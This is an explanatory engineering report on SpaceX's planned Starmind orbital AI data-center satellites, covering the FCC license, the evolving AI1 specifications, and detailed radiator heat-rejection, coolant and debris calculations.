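# Heat, radiation and latency: the engineering obstacles to SpaceX's Starmind orbital AI data centers

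## What is Starmind, and what did commentators doubt in July 2026?

Starmind is a plan by SpaceX, Elon Musk's American rocket and satellite company, to run artificial intelligence on satellites in low Earth orbit (up to about 2,000 kilometers above the ground). Each satellite would carry AI chips, power them with sunlight and send the results down to Earth. SpaceX applied for permission in January 2026 and named the project in June. On November 25, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that licenses satellite radio, authorized up to a million of the satellites. According to Slashdot's *The Space-Based Data Center Hype Machine Is Already In Orbit*, there are roughly 14,500 active satellites of all kinds, and about two thirds of them belong to SpaceX. No Starmind satellite had reached orbit by early December 2026.

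An orbital data center is a satellite, or a group of satellites working together, whose main job is computing rather than relaying signals or taking pictures. According to Smith (2026), in *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*, the Secure World Foundation, a nonprofit that studies the long-term use of space, lists nine companies that plan to build them, five of them American. Only SpaceX had its license by late November.

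The case for orbital data centers rests mostly on electricity. On its project web page, *Starmind*, SpaceX cites "the growing difficulty of finding electrical power sources on Earth", with land and cooling as further limits. Above the atmosphere, a square meter facing the Sun receives about 1,360 watts, with no clouds and, in the right orbit, hardly any night. A smaller solar array can therefore supply the same energy, but the chips cost the same. SpaceX also has its own use for the computing, because it has run a frontier AI lab since acquiring the AI company xAI. Still, Forethought's first impression, in *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?*, is that orbit is very unlikely to take a meaningful share of new data center capacity, say more than 10 percent, in the next few years.

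SpaceX told investors that its goal is 100 gigawatts of orbital computing a year, according to *Starmind*, a briefing for the trade newsletter Satellite Insights (Canales, 2026). At the 120 kilowatts per satellite that SpaceX lists, this would take more than 800,000 new satellites every year. The first page of the company's application refers to the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilizations by how much energy they command. The FCC explained the term in a footnote to its February notice.

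### How one satellite works

The first design is called AI1. Unfolded, it is 70 meters from wingtip to wingtip and 20 meters tall. Its solar array powers a computing payload equivalent to about one rack, the cabinet of chips that forms the basic unit of an AI data center on the ground. Chips do no mechanical work and store almost no energy, so practically all the electricity they use becomes heat. A loop of pumped liquid coolant carries this heat from the chips to a radiator, a panel that sheds it by emitting infrared light.

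AI1 would send the results by laser to Starlink, SpaceX's existing internet constellation, which would pass them to the ground. According to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan for Up to 1 Million Orbital Compute* (2026), the license covers radio for backup and emergency commands and status reports, while laser links remain the main connection between satellites.

SpaceX lists a peak computing power of 150 kilowatts for its AI1 satellite and an average of 120 kilowatts, about what a hundred American homes use. Reports often confuse peak and average power. Peak power is the most the payload can draw for a short time. Average power is what it draws over a long period, and it determines how much work the satellite does and how much heat its radiator has to shed. SpaceX also lists 70 kilowatts per ton of satellite, which implies that one AI1 weighs around two tons.

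SpaceX says each satellite would compute locally and send back results, a design that suits inference much better than training. Training creates a model by repeatedly adjusting its parameters, which for the largest models requires many thousands of chips constantly exchanging data. Inference runs a finished model to get answers, and a single rack can serve many users without relying on other racks.

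The orbit matters as much as the hardware because it determines how much sunlight a satellite gets. A sun-synchronous orbit keeps nearly the same angle to the sunlight all year. It is a near-polar orbit, tilted about 98 degrees to the equator, and the pull of the Earth's equatorial bulge turns its plane by just under one degree a day, matching the Earth's progress around the Sun. Without this turning, the plane would keep a fixed direction among the stars, the angle of the sunlight would change as the Earth moved around the Sun, and for part of the year the satellite would spend a third of every orbit in the dark. In the dawn-dusk version, as Smith explains, the satellite crosses the equator at about 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. local time and follows the line between day and night, with the Sun always off to one side.

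SpaceX describes the sunlight in Starmind's orbit as continuous, which is nearly right. Engadget's *SpaceX to use NVIDIA GPUs for its Starmind project* puts it at 98 percent of the time. The gap arises because the tilt of the Earth's axis lets the satellite pass through the Earth's shadow around one of the two solstices. At an altitude of 600 kilometers, the geometry gives up to 20 minutes of darkness per orbit for about three months a year. Near 1,000 kilometers, it gives up to 13 minutes for about two months. This darkness is only a minor problem for Starmind. To keep computing through 20 minutes of it at 120 kilowatts, an AI1 would need about 40 kilowatt-hours from batteries, less than many electric cars carry. It could also idle its chips until sunlight returned.

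### A design that kept changing

Whether AI1 can cool itself depends on how much power it draws and how big its radiator is. Both figures changed during 2026, and commentators disagree partly because they use figures from different months.

The earliest version was called "AI Sat Mini". Michigan Public (2026) reported in early April that Musk had recently shown it in a presentation, with solar arrays about 180 meters across. By June SpaceX had a smaller craft, AI1, with the figures given above and a radiator of 110 square meters. In July Musk raised the power so that each satellite could hold an NVL72, a system from the chip company Nvidia that links 72 AI chips so closely that they work as one machine. Press reports put the new power at about 250 kilowatts peak and 160 kilowatts average. In early August, on a call with investors, Musk announced that Nvidia would supply the chips, and Engadget's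 account of the plan after that call gives a third set of numbers. The width has settled at 70 to 75 meters, which is the figure that Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, gives for the satellites that the FCC authorized in November.

| Date (2026) | Where the figures come from | Computing power | Radiator | Other figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
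| March | Musk's presentation of "AI Sat Mini", via Michigan Public | – | – | Solar arrays about 180 m across |
| June | SpaceX's AI1 design; all but the radiator area also on the web page of SpaceX | 150 kW peak, 120 kW average | 110 m² | 70 m wingspan, 20 m height, 70 kW per ton |
| July | Musk, via press reports | About 250 kW peak, 160 kW average | – | Room for one NVL72 |
| August | SpaceX's plans, via Engadget | 175 kW average | About 1,700 square feet (158 m²) | 210 kW solar array |
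| November | FCC authorization, via Szondy | – | – | 70 to 75 m across |

The sources conflict in two places. SpaceX's page gives the June figures, while the larger ones come from Musk's remarks and the press. The average power is 160 kilowatts in the July reports but 175 in Engadget's, which may reflect another increase or a different way of counting. Engadget's wording, "up to 175kW of computing power on average", is unclear because "up to" describes a peak and "on average" does not.

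Still, the figures are more consistent than the confusion suggests. Between June and August the average power rose by 46 percent and the radiator area by 44 percent, so each square meter of radiator must shed about the same amount of heat in both designs, roughly 1.1 kilowatts on average. SpaceX seems to have enlarged the radiator to cool the bigger computer, rather than assuming that the radiator would get better. The solar array is also plausible, since cells that convert 25 to 30 percent of sunlight need 500 to 600 square meters to produce 210 kilowatts, and that area fits within a craft of 70 by 20 meters.

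The peak figure is harder to reconcile with the others. If the July figure of 250 kilowatts still holds, the satellite can draw at least 40 kilowatts more than its array produces, and batteries have to supply the difference. The heat load per square meter would also be higher at peak than in the June design, about 1.6 kilowatts against 1.4. The satellite can therefore run at its highest power only in short bursts, whose length depends on how much heat the coolant and the structure can absorb before the chips overheat. The average is the safer number to use for most purposes.

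### What the critics said in July

The July article that listed heat, radiation and latency together appeared in *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of the main professional body for electrical engineers. Musk had predicted that space would become the cheapest place to run AI within a few years. According to Slashdot's summary, the article argued that orbital data centers remain far from practical, both economically and technically. It said that a million satellites would require a huge increase in launches and satellite manufacturing, and it named cooling, radiation, maintenance, latency, debris and interference with astronomy as "major unresolved obstacles". These objections cast more doubt on the schedule than on the physics, since nobody has yet shown how to overcome the obstacles at this scale, but a working satellite could resolve them.

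Other July commentary was milder or focused on cost. On July 11, Zlatev (2026) wrote in *SpaceX lists AI1 satellite cooling specs for Starmind data center in space* that the project had clearly moved past the idea stage, but left open whether SpaceX could scale it to a million satellites. On July 17, Sandle (2026), in *Space data centres*, listed the attractions as plentiful solar energy, no competition for land and water, and perhaps eventually new forms of distributed computing. The consulting firm Bain concluded in a July brief, cited by Engadget, that launches would have to become many times cheaper before the idea made economic sense.

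For the detail behind the July list one has to look at what specialists said in the months around it.

Ariel Ekblaw, co-founder of Rendezvous Robotics, gave the clearest explanation of the heat problem at an early June conference covered by Axios' *How data centers in space could become a reality* (2026). "Space is not cold in the way that the common conception thinks it is," Ekblaw said, comparing the servers to little volcanoes. On Earth, moving air or water carries heat away from a hot object. In a vacuum, the object can lose heat only by radiating infrared light, which requires a large surface. Even Smith, a careful reporter on space policy, wrote in November that orbital data centers need no cooling water because space is so cold. They don't need water, but a low outside temperature is not enough to cool them when there is no air or water around them to absorb the heat.

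Brookings, the Washington think tank, went further than Ekblaw. It calls the cooling strategy of ground data centers "almost impossible" in a vacuum and cites a calculation that a single orbital data center would need 2.15 million square feet (about 200,000 square meters) of radiator. That figure doesn't rule out Starmind, because it describes one very large facility, with as much radiator area as some 1,800 AI1 satellites in the June design. SpaceX proposes to divide the computing into rack-sized units, each with its own radiator. Whether each radiator can cool its unit is a fair question, but a much smaller one than how to cool the whole facility.

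SpaceX presents cooling as an advantage. It says on its page that heat "radiates freely into the vacuum of space" and that, without chillers, fans and cooling towers, the satellites use about a tenth as much power for cooling as data centers on the ground. Ekblaw's complaint and SpaceX's claim can both be true. SpaceX is counting the electricity the cooling system uses, which may well be small if the system only has to pump liquid around a loop. The critics are counting the area and weight of the panel that has to be launched.

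The radiation argument is about fast particles from the Sun and deep space. A single particle can flip a bit in a chip from 0 to 1 or back, which engineers call a single-event upset. The energy a chip absorbs over the years, called the total ionizing dose, also wears it out. Benjamin Lee, a professor of electrical and systems engineering at the University of Pennsylvania, told Engadget in February that the newest chips are the most prone to flipped bits, because smaller transistors use less electric charge to represent a 1. Lee did not claim that this would stop an orbital data center from working. Modern computers can detect such errors and sometimes correct them, but he said "having to do that again and again" slows the machine down. The lost efficiency matters because Starmind's purpose is to compete with computers on the ground, which are slowed much less by these errors.

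Latency, the time a message takes to arrive, was the least explained of the three obstacles. The term covers two delays. One is the trip between a user and a satellite. If the satellite is 600 kilometers directly overhead, light takes only two milliseconds to cover the distance each way. The other is the trip between satellites when a job is too big for one of them. Chips in neighboring satellites would be much farther apart than chips in neighboring racks on the ground, which are separated by a few meters. They would also have to share laser links with limited bandwidth, the amount of data a link carries each second. SpaceX calls both its orbit and its laser connections "low-latency" but gives no figure for either. Some sympathetic coverage concedes part of the point. Noqta, a technology site, expects orbital computing to be especially worthwhile for work that can tolerate a delay.

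This second delay results from how SpaceX has addressed the heat problem. A single giant orbital data center would keep its chips close together but need the enormous radiator that Brookings describes. SpaceX has instead chosen a million small satellites, each with a modest radiator, which makes cooling easier but large-scale training harder because the chips are far apart. Critics who cite both the giant radiator and the delay between satellites are combining problems from two different designs, and nobody has proposed a design that has both.

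The critics claimed less than the headlines did. None of them argued that the laws of physics forbid a satellite like AI1. Brookings applied "almost impossible" only to using ground-style cooling in orbit. *Spectrum* argued that the obstacles remained unresolved, while Lee and Bain were concerned with lost computing time and launch prices.

### Musk's answer: no "magic"

Musk's general reply predates the July articles. In a June promotional video quoted by Engadget, he said that "there's not some magic that's necessary that doesn't exist", and that much of the technology was already in the Starlink V3 satellites. SpaceX's page likewise describes the AI satellites as proven technology and "more streamlined" than the Starlink satellites the company already builds in large numbers.

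The reply is partly convincing. Starlink has given SpaceX long experience with solar arrays, laser links and building satellites by the thousand, which few other companies have. It is less relevant to the problems the critics raised. Starlink satellites relay data and do not carry a full rack of the newest AI chips, so they have never had to shed a rack's worth of heat or keep 72 tightly coupled processors running through years of radiation. "No magic" also answers the claim that orbital data centers are impossible, which the July critics mostly did not make. Even if every component exists, the assembled system could still be unreliable or cost more than a data center in Texas.

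SpaceX itself lists three limiting factors: the mass that rockets can lift to orbit, the supply of power and the supply of AI chips. The company does not mention radiation on the page, and it presents cooling and latency only as selling points. It may regard radiation, cooling and latency as solved in principle, or it may prefer to discuss them elsewhere.

### The license and the launch dates

The FCC's order, DA 26-1273, granted only part of SpaceX's application for a million satellites and deferred another part. SpaceX had asked for altitudes from 500 to 2,000 kilometers, and the order allows six orbital shells between 500 and 1,002 kilometers. Canales, who once worked for Viasat, one of the companies that opposed the application, points out that the FCC accepted SpaceX's plan for avoiding debris only below 600 kilometers, while SpaceX's layout puts nearly all the satellites above that.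 SpaceX posts no bond, and the deadlines are generous, requiring one satellite by November 25, 2033, 100,000 by 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and the rest by 2040.

The engineering doubts of July played little part in the FCC's decision. The opponents on record were Amazon's satellite subsidiary Kuiper Systems, Viasat and the American Astronomical Society. EconoTimes reports that they objected to debris, collision risks and the effects on astronomy. SpaceX had answered its objectors in March in its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026). The FCC said it was not its role to decide whether orbital data centers make commercial sense. So the license is not evidence that AI1 will or won't work. Canales expects a demonstration and perhaps a pilot fleet, but nothing near the full constellation.

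SpaceX plans to begin launches six years before the first deadline. Musk told investors in August that AI1 launches would begin in 2027, which Engadget called optimistic "even for the notoriously optimistic Musk". Sources differ on when in 2027. According to SpaceX's page, a new factory in Bastrop, Texas, will produce thousands of satellites "starting as soon as late 2027", while Noqta reports prototype tests in early 2027 and mass production later that year. Noqta is not a strong source, but its version would reconcile the dates, since a few test satellites would come before mass production.

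Wall (2026) reports in *The heart of Starmind* that on December 1 Nvidia announced Kyber Galaxy, a version of its NVL72 system designed with SpaceX for use in orbit. It fits 72 AI chips and 36 ordinary processors into a third of the usual space and is due to launch in 2027, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth*. AI1 is too big for Falcon 9, SpaceX's workhorse rocket, so the plan depends on the much larger Starship, which had reached orbit twice, according to Canales.

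## Why is it hard to shed heat in space, and how large must a radiator be?

A satellite has no air or water around it to carry heat away, so it can cool itself only by radiating heat, mostly as invisible infrared light. Hot objects on Earth radiate heat too, but a fan or pump removes much more. A thermos keeps coffee hot because the vacuum between its walls leaves heat almost no way to escape except radiation.

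The dark sky is about 3 degrees above absolute zero, so it sends almost no heat back to a satellite, but it doesn't make the satellite give off more heat. That depends only on the temperature, area and surface of the radiator. Igor Bargatin, a mechanical engineer at the University of Pennsylvania, told the magazine *Aerospace America* that infrared radiation is the only option and "just needs a lot of area".

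A satellite must shed heat at about the same rate as it uses electrical power. In *Orbital Data Centers*, Turyshev (2026), of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, neglects the light that leaves through the laser links because it carries so little of the total. Turyshev also counts the power used by pumps, power converters and steering, so a satellite's heat output is slightly higher than its computing power.

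*Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (Gaalema, Indyk and Staley, 2026) lists the power of Rubin, the Nvidia AI chip in the system that SpaceX plans to launch, as 1,800 watts. At 45 °C, a good radiating surface gives off about 520 watts per square meter, so one chip needs about 3.4 square meters of radiator. The 72 chips in an NVL72 need about 250 square meters, or half that if the panel radiates from both sides.

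### The law that sizes a radiator

Engineers calculate the size with the Stefan-Boltzmann law. For a flat panel that radiates from both faces and absorbs nothing, it reads:

P = 2εσAT⁴

P is the heat the panel sheds, in watts. A is the area of one face in square meters, and the 2 accounts for the panel's two faces. T is the temperature in kelvin, which is the Celsius temperature plus 273. The physical constant σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power. The emissivity, ε, measures how well the surface radiates heat compared with a perfect emitter, which has an emissivity of 1. Turyshev gives 0.8 to 0.95 as the usual range for radiators, and the calculations below use 0.9.

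Temperature matters most, because the heat a radiator sheds rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. In an example from Turyshev, warming a radiator from 350 to 385 kelvin (77 to 112 °C) raises its absolute temperature by a tenth and the heat it sheds by 46 percent. Shedding the same amount of heat then takes about two thirds of the area.

### How hot AI1's radiator would run

In June, AI1 had a radiator of 110 square meters and a peak computing power of 150 kilowatts. At that peak, the radiator must shed 1,364 watts per square meter of panel, or 682 watts per square meter from each face. Dividing 682 by εσ and taking the fourth root gives a radiator temperature of 340 kelvin, or about 67 °C.

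This assumes that 110 square meters is the area of the panel, which sheds heat from both faces. TechSpot reports "up to 110 square meters" of deployable liquid radiators, which could instead be the combined area of the two faces. Each square meter of surface would then have to shed all 1,364 watts, and the radiator's temperature would be about 131 °C.

SpaceX's figure for the radiator, about 1,400 watts per square meter, gives roughly 150 kilowatts when multiplied by 110 square meters, whether that area is the panel's or the total of both faces. The context indicates that it is panel area. In SpaceX's June video, transcribed as *Elon Musk's Full SpaceX Update From Today* (2026), engineer Ian Dahl, appearing with Musk, gives the figure and describes "double-sided radiators radiating both sides". In the same sentence, Dahl gives 250 watts per square meter for the solar array, which can only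 mean panel area, and it would be odd to count the radiator differently.

A radiator at 131 °C would also be hotter than the chips can safely get, and heat flows by itself only from hotter things to colder ones. A heat pump, the machine inside a refrigerator, could move heat from the chips to a hotter radiator, but SpaceX advertises AI1 as needing no chillers. So the 110 square meters are almost certainly panel area, and 1,400 watts per square meter corresponds to a radiator temperature of about 69 °C.

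In July Musk raised the peak to about 250 kilowatts, which would heat the June radiator to 113 °C, again too hot. With the August figures, an average of 175 kilowatts and a radiator of about 158 square meters, the temperature would be about 50 °C. Some of that drop comes from comparing a peak with an average. The June design would run at 48 °C at its average of 120 kilowatts, so the larger satellite would be about as hot as the smaller one.

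### Heat from the Sun, the Earth and the satellite itself

All these temperatures are too low, because a real radiator also absorbs heat. If each square meter of surface absorbs q watts on average, the law becomes:

P = 2A(εσT⁴ − q)

Direct sunlight could add more heat than any other outside source, but it is also the easiest to avoid. If one face of the June radiator pointed at the Sun and absorbed a fifth of the light, as an ordinary white coating might, it would take in about 270 watts per square meter, and the panel would warm from 67 to 83 °C at peak power. SpaceX plans to keep the radiator "knife edge to the sun", in Dahl's words, so that sunlight strikes only its thin rim.

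Sunlight also reflects off the Earth, but this is a minor problem in a dawn-dusk orbit because the ground below is dim. A white coating reflects most of this light too.

A coating doesn't help against the Earth's infrared glow, because the glow's wavelengths are close to those the radiator emits, and a surface that emits well at a given wavelength also absorbs well at it. Gaalema and colleagues calculated the effect for a panel with the Earth to its side in a dawn-dusk orbit. The back of the panel had to shed 368 watts per square meter in deep space and 402 in orbit at 600 kilometers, so the Earth added 34. At 1,000 kilometers it added 24. A textbook calculation based on how much of the panel's view the Earth fills gives closer to 55 watts at 600 kilometers, but the difference changes the radiator's temperature by only about 3 °C.

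The panel's orientation matters more. The satellite can keep the panel's edge toward the Sun and still roll around the line to the Sun. If the panel stands upright, both faces absorb heat from the Earth at an angle. If it lies flat, one face points straight down and absorbs about 180 watts per square meter from the Earth, while the other absorbs none. In the June design at peak power, the upright panel would run at 71 °C and the flat one at about 78 °C.

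The satellite's own solar array can also heat the radiator. A radiator at right angles to a large array still faces part of it, and the array is hot from the Sun. Where the radiator faces something as hot as itself, it receives as much heat as it emits. Turyshev accounts for this with a view factor, the share of the radiator's emitted heat that escapes to space. Turyshev gives a range of 0.7 to 0.9 and uses 0.85 in an example. SpaceX has not published a view factor for AI1.

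The table applies these corrections one after the other. It uses 34 watts per square meter from the Earth on each face and treats all computing power as heat.

| Case | Heat | Panel area | No absorbed heat | With the Earth's infrared | Also with a view factor of 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June design, average | 120 kW | 110 m² | 48 °C | 53 °C | 67 °C |
| June design, peak | 150 kW | 110 m² | 67 °C | 71 °C | 85 °C |
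| July peak on the June radiator | 250 kW | 110 m² | 113 °C | 116 °C | 132 °C |
| August design, average | 175 kW | 158 m² | 50 °C | 54 °C | 68 °C |
| July peak on the August radiator | 250 kW | 158 m² | 80 °C | 83 °C | 98 °C |

The Earth's warmth does raise the temperature, as critics stress, but only by 3 to 5 °C. The view factor matters more. It adds about 14 °C, and nobody outside SpaceX seems to know its value.

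The base case in Turyshev's general model requires 2,500 square meters of radiating surface per megawatt of computing. The June version of SpaceX's AI1 has 220 square meters, counting both faces, for an average of 120 kilowatts, or about 1,830 square meters per megawatt. To match the model's base case, its radiator would have to be about a third larger.

### How hot can the coolant be?

Whether 50 or 70 °C is acceptable depends on the chips. Heat from a chip passes through its packaging, a metal plate with coolant running through it, the coolant and finally the panel. Each layer must be cooler than the one before for heat to flow, so the chip is always much hotter than the radiator.

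According to Gaalema and colleagues, Nvidia specifies 45 °C liquid coolant for Rubin, and they estimate that the chip then runs at 85 to 90 °C. Nvidia requires the chip to stay below 105 °C, above which it has to throttle, or slow down to produce less heat. Gaalema and colleagues put the warmest coolant that avoids throttling at 60 °C. Forethought says modern chips throttle at 83 to 85 °C, but it assumes a smaller temperature gap between chip and coolant, so its coolant limit is similar, at perhaps 40 to 60 °C.

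With the Earth's infrared included, the June radiator could shed about 108 kilowatts at the 45 °C limit and the August radiator about 155, which is 10 to 12 percent less than their satellites' average computing power of 120 and 175 kilowatts. At the 60 °C limit they could shed 131 and 188 kilowatts, 7 to 9 percent more than those averages. Neither radiator could shed as much heat as its satellite produces at peak power.

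This comparison treats the panel and the coolant as equally warm, which is only roughly true. The panel's surface is a little cooler than the liquid inside it, so it radiates less heat. But the 45 °C limit applies to coolant entering the computer, and the coolant comes out warmer, so the average temperature over the whole panel can be somewhat higher, which partly offsets the first error.

So AI1 can shed its heat on paper, but with very little margin. With a view factor of 0.85, the two panels at 60 °C would shed only 110 and 158 kilowatts, and the chips would have to throttle even at average power. SpaceX could respond with a somewhat larger panel, a better layout or chips that tolerate warmer coolant. Nvidia may have designed the orbital version of its chips to do so.

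More electricity wouldn't help. Jin's *Каждый спутник Star Mind от Маска получит панели мощностью свыше 250 кВт* (2026) reported in October that each satellite would have solar panels of more than 250 kilowatts. An array that size could supply the July peak without batteries while in sunlight, but the August radiator would settle at 83 °C, far above the coolant's ceiling, unless SpaceX has enlarged it since. GeekRadar's *NVIDIA’s Kyber Galaxy fits 72 GPUs into a smaller box* (2026) makes the same point about the December announcement, that a satellite can have enough power for a heavy job and still have to throttle. Nvidia gives a peak of 3.6 exaflops per satellite (3.6 billion billion calculations a second, in a low-precision format) but no figure for sustained performance.

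### Why not simply run hotter?

One way to shrink the radiator is to let everything run hotter. To shed 120 kilowatts, a panel needs an area of 123 square meters at 45 °C, 101 at 60 °C and 74 at 85 °C.

Running hot harms the chips in two ways. The first is by increasing leakage, the small current that passes through a transistor even when it is switched off. This wastes power even while the chip is idle. Designers can use transistors that leak less, but these need a higher voltage. The chip then uses more energy for every calculation, because the energy of each switching operation rises with the square of the voltage.

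Gaalema and colleagues estimated how this would change the energy Rubin needs to produce one token, the word or piece of a word that a language model generates at each step. The first four columns below give their estimates for liquid cooling. The last two combine these with the Stefan-Boltzmann law to give the radiator area needed for the same number of tokens per second, with the area at 45 °C set to 100.

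| Coolant | Chip | Clock speed | Energy per token | Radiator area for the same work | Solar array for the same work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 °C | 85–90 °C | 2.38 GHz | 0.213 J | 100 | 100 |
| 60 °C | 103–105 °C | 2.05 GHz | 0.274 J | 106 | 129 |
| 85 °C | 105 °C, throttled | 1.35 GHz | 0.322 J | 92 | 151 |

If these estimates are right, going from 45 to 60 °C has no benefit. Each watt needs 18 percent less radiator, but each token needs 29 percent more watts, so the radiator ends up slightly larger and the solar array much larger. At 85 °C the radiator shrinks by 8 percent, but the chips, which are by far the most expensive thing on board, run at little more than half speed.

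Gaalema and colleagues extrapolated these estimates from Nvidia's published figures at 45 °C, and they note that the other rows would need experiments to confirm them. They are also promoting their own design, which depends on keeping chips cool. Still, the direction of the effect follows from ordinary semiconductor physics, and even if the true penalty were half as large, it would cancel most of the gain from a smaller radiator.

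Running chips hotter also shortens their life. Engineers usually estimate wear with the Arrhenius equation, in which the rate of processes such as corrosion or the slow drift of metal atoms rises exponentially with temperature. With an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts, a common assumption for silicon chips, a chip at 105 °C wears out about three times as fast as one at 85 °C, though the exact ratio depends on what fails first. An operator on the ground could replace the chips sooner, but that isn't an option in orbit.

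The opposite approach is to use a larger, cooler radiator. A satellite already needs a solar array several times as large as its radiator. In the June design, the array would cover about 600 square meters at Dahl's 250 watts per square meter. Gaalema and colleagues propose to spread the chips over the back of the array and use that whole surface as a radiator. Each panel, about 1.7 by 1.7 meters, would carry one kilowatt of computing and a flat sealed chamber of water vapor to spread the heat. They expect the back surface to be about 35 °C and the chips near 40 °C, which would nearly eliminate the trade-off between keeping the chips cool and keeping the radiator small. The design would also require custom chips, custom panels and much more distance between processors, whereas SpaceX wants to use Nvidia's rack largely unmodified. The Californian company Sophia Space is developing thin tiles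 on the same principle, and told O'Callaghan that 2,000 of them would provide a megawatt.

### "Free" and "impossible"

Musk said in the June video that cooling is "actually much easier in space than it is on Earth", because a satellite can simply radiate its heat away. That is a fair description of the electricity cooling needs, but it is misleading about the hardware. Musk seems to know this, since moments later he lists radiators among the things SpaceX needs in large quantities. AI1 requires about 0.9 square meters of panel per kilowatt of average computing power in both the June and August versions.

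A data center can be cooled in a vacuum, despite claims that this is impossible. A panel of 110 square meters at about 53 °C can shed 120 kilowatts, even after accounting for the infrared it absorbs from Earth, and that calculation is undisputed. The International Space Station generates 75 to 90 kilowatts of continuous power, according to O'Callaghan, and must radiate nearly all of it away as infrared light. Its radiators are much colder than AI1's would be. Forethought puts the ammonia leaving them at about −40 °C, and calculates that coolant at 20 to 40 °C sheds 2.5 to 3.3 times as much heat per square meter.

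The station doesn't show that anyone can do this cheaply and in bulk. One AI1 must shed somewhat more heat than the whole station, using hardware that a factory can make by the thousand. SpaceX's goal is to add 100 gigawatts of orbital computing a year. At 0.9 square meters per kilowatt, that would require about 90 square kilometers of new radiator each year, roughly one and a half times the area of Manhattan.

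## How would SpaceX's liquid radiator work, and what could go wrong with it?

An AI1 satellite's chips sit in a box about a third the size of a data-center rack. SpaceX plans to use pumped liquid to carry their heat to a radiator panel as large as an apartment.

### From the chip to the panel

Each chip sits against a cold plate, a metal block with fine channels for the coolant. In Nvidia's Rubin systems on Earth, the coolant enters at up to 45 °C and leaves at about 55 °C, according to TechRadar. If AI1 kept this 10-degree rise, a water-based coolant would need to flow at almost 3 kilograms a second to carry away 120 kilowatts.

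The warm liquid then runs through narrow tubes in the radiator, transfers its heat to both faces of the panel and returns to the chips. Cooling loops in data centers on the ground differ only in the radiator. Nvidia's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* describes a closed loop that operators fill once for the life of the building, with large outdoor radiator coils that release the heat into the air.

SpaceX's claim that cooling uses little power looks sound. With a pressure drop of 2 bar and a 50 percent efficient pump, moving that much water takes a little over one kilowatt, or about 1 percent of the power used for computing.

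Nvidia supplies only the first part of this chain and, according to its product page, leaves the spacecraft, solar arrays and cooling to its partners. In March its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said "we have to figure out how to cool these systems out in space" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). For Starmind, cooling is mainly SpaceX's responsibility.

### Spare loops, shielding and a panel edge-on to the Sun

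In June SpaceX announced redundant pumping loops and shielding against micrometeoroids (natural grains of rock and metal), according to Quartz. Zlatev says the shielding is also meant to stop orbital debris.

"Redundant" could mean that two loops each serve half the panel, so losing one would halve the cooling. At the 60 °C coolant limit, the surviving half of the June radiator could shed about 65 kilowatts, a little over half the average load. It could also mean that the tubes of both loops run side by side through the whole panel, so either loop could use nearly all of it. This layout would cool much better after a pump failure, but it would need more tubing, and each loop's pumps would have to handle the full flow.

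A radiator is hard to shield from impacts. Objects in low orbit often collide at around 10 kilometers a second, and at that speed a grain smaller than a millimeter can pierce a thin tube. Designers usually protect a spacecraft's wall by putting a thin sheet some distance in front of it. The grain shatters on the sheet, and the wall only has to stop the fragments. On a radiator, the sheet would block the infrared. SpaceX probably either buries the tubes in the middle of the panel, so that the panel's skin breaks up the grain, or thickens the tube walls. Armoring the whole surface would add too much weight, since one millimeter of aluminum on both faces of a 110-square-meter panel weighs about 600 kilograms.

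Keeping the radiator edge-on to the Sun is the simplest of the announced features. The solar array has to face the Sun anyway, so a radiator fixed at right angles to it stays edge-on. The International Space Station flies in a different kind of orbit and has to turn its main radiators out of the sunlight on rotating joints that carry liquid ammonia.

An edge-on panel runs about 7 °C cooler at peak power if it stands upright than if it lies flat, but an upright panel also faces forward, which exposes it to more debris. Debris in near-circular orbits arrives from ahead and from the sides, nearly level with the horizon, so it can hit the full face of an upright panel but little more than the rim of a flat one. SpaceX has not said which position it prefers.

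### What SpaceX has not disclosed

SpaceX has not disclosed the coolant, its temperature, the mass of the panel or the results of any test at full load. TechSpot's *Nvidia's Kyber Galaxy is a space-ready Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not published Kyber Galaxy's power draw, which makes it hard to judge how large the radiator must be.

The choice of coolant matters most because several other choices depend on it. TechSpot (2026) describes water as unlikely and ammonia as more plausible for the June design. Hugh Lewis, a professor of astronautics at the University of Birmingham, doesn't expect water either because of its freezing and boiling points, according to an article that the blog paserbyp reposted.

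Ammonia stays liquid down to −78 °C, but at 60 °C its vapor pressure is about 26 bar, more than ten times the pressure in a car tire, so the tubes must be strong. It also corrodes copper, the usual metal for cold plates. SpaceX would have to make the cold plates from another metal or use two fluids, with a heat exchanger passing heat from a water-based loop at the chips to an ammonia loop in the panel. The space station does this to keep toxic ammonia away from the crew. The water loop would have to be warmer than the ammonia loop, perhaps by 5 degrees, and AI1 has few degrees to spare.

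Water mixed with glycol, as in a car engine, would avoid the corrosion. A strong mixture freezes at around −35 °C, but it thickens as it cools, which makes it harder to pump.

### Leaks, stopped pumps and stuck hinges

A leak is the most obvious danger. A water-based loop at 3 bar would lose about 40 kilograms of coolant an hour through a hole one millimeter wide. Valves would have to close off the damaged section within minutes, and a small tank would have to replace the lost coolant. Dividing the loop into more sections would reduce the loss from each puncture, but every extra valve adds weight and can leak or stick. Engineers could also confine the pumped liquid to a few well-protected pipes and use heat pipes to spread the heat across the panel. These are sealed tubes in which a fluid evaporates at the warm end and condenses at the cool end. A puncture in one would disable only that pipe.

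Such a leak happened in December 2022, when a Soyuz capsule docked at the space station lost its coolant through a hole less than a millimeter wide. Russia's space agency blamed a micrometeoroid and sent up an uncrewed capsule as a replacement.

Forethought considers debris a modest threat, because Starlink has had no confirmed failures from debris strikes in about 27,000 satellite-years. But Starlink satellites don't have large coolant panels, so their record is weaker evidence about AI1. A grain that pierces a solar array destroys a cell or two and the satellite keeps working, whereas the same hole in a coolant tube can empty a loop. AI1 would also fly in sun-synchronous orbit, which Forethought describes as one of the regions with the most debris.

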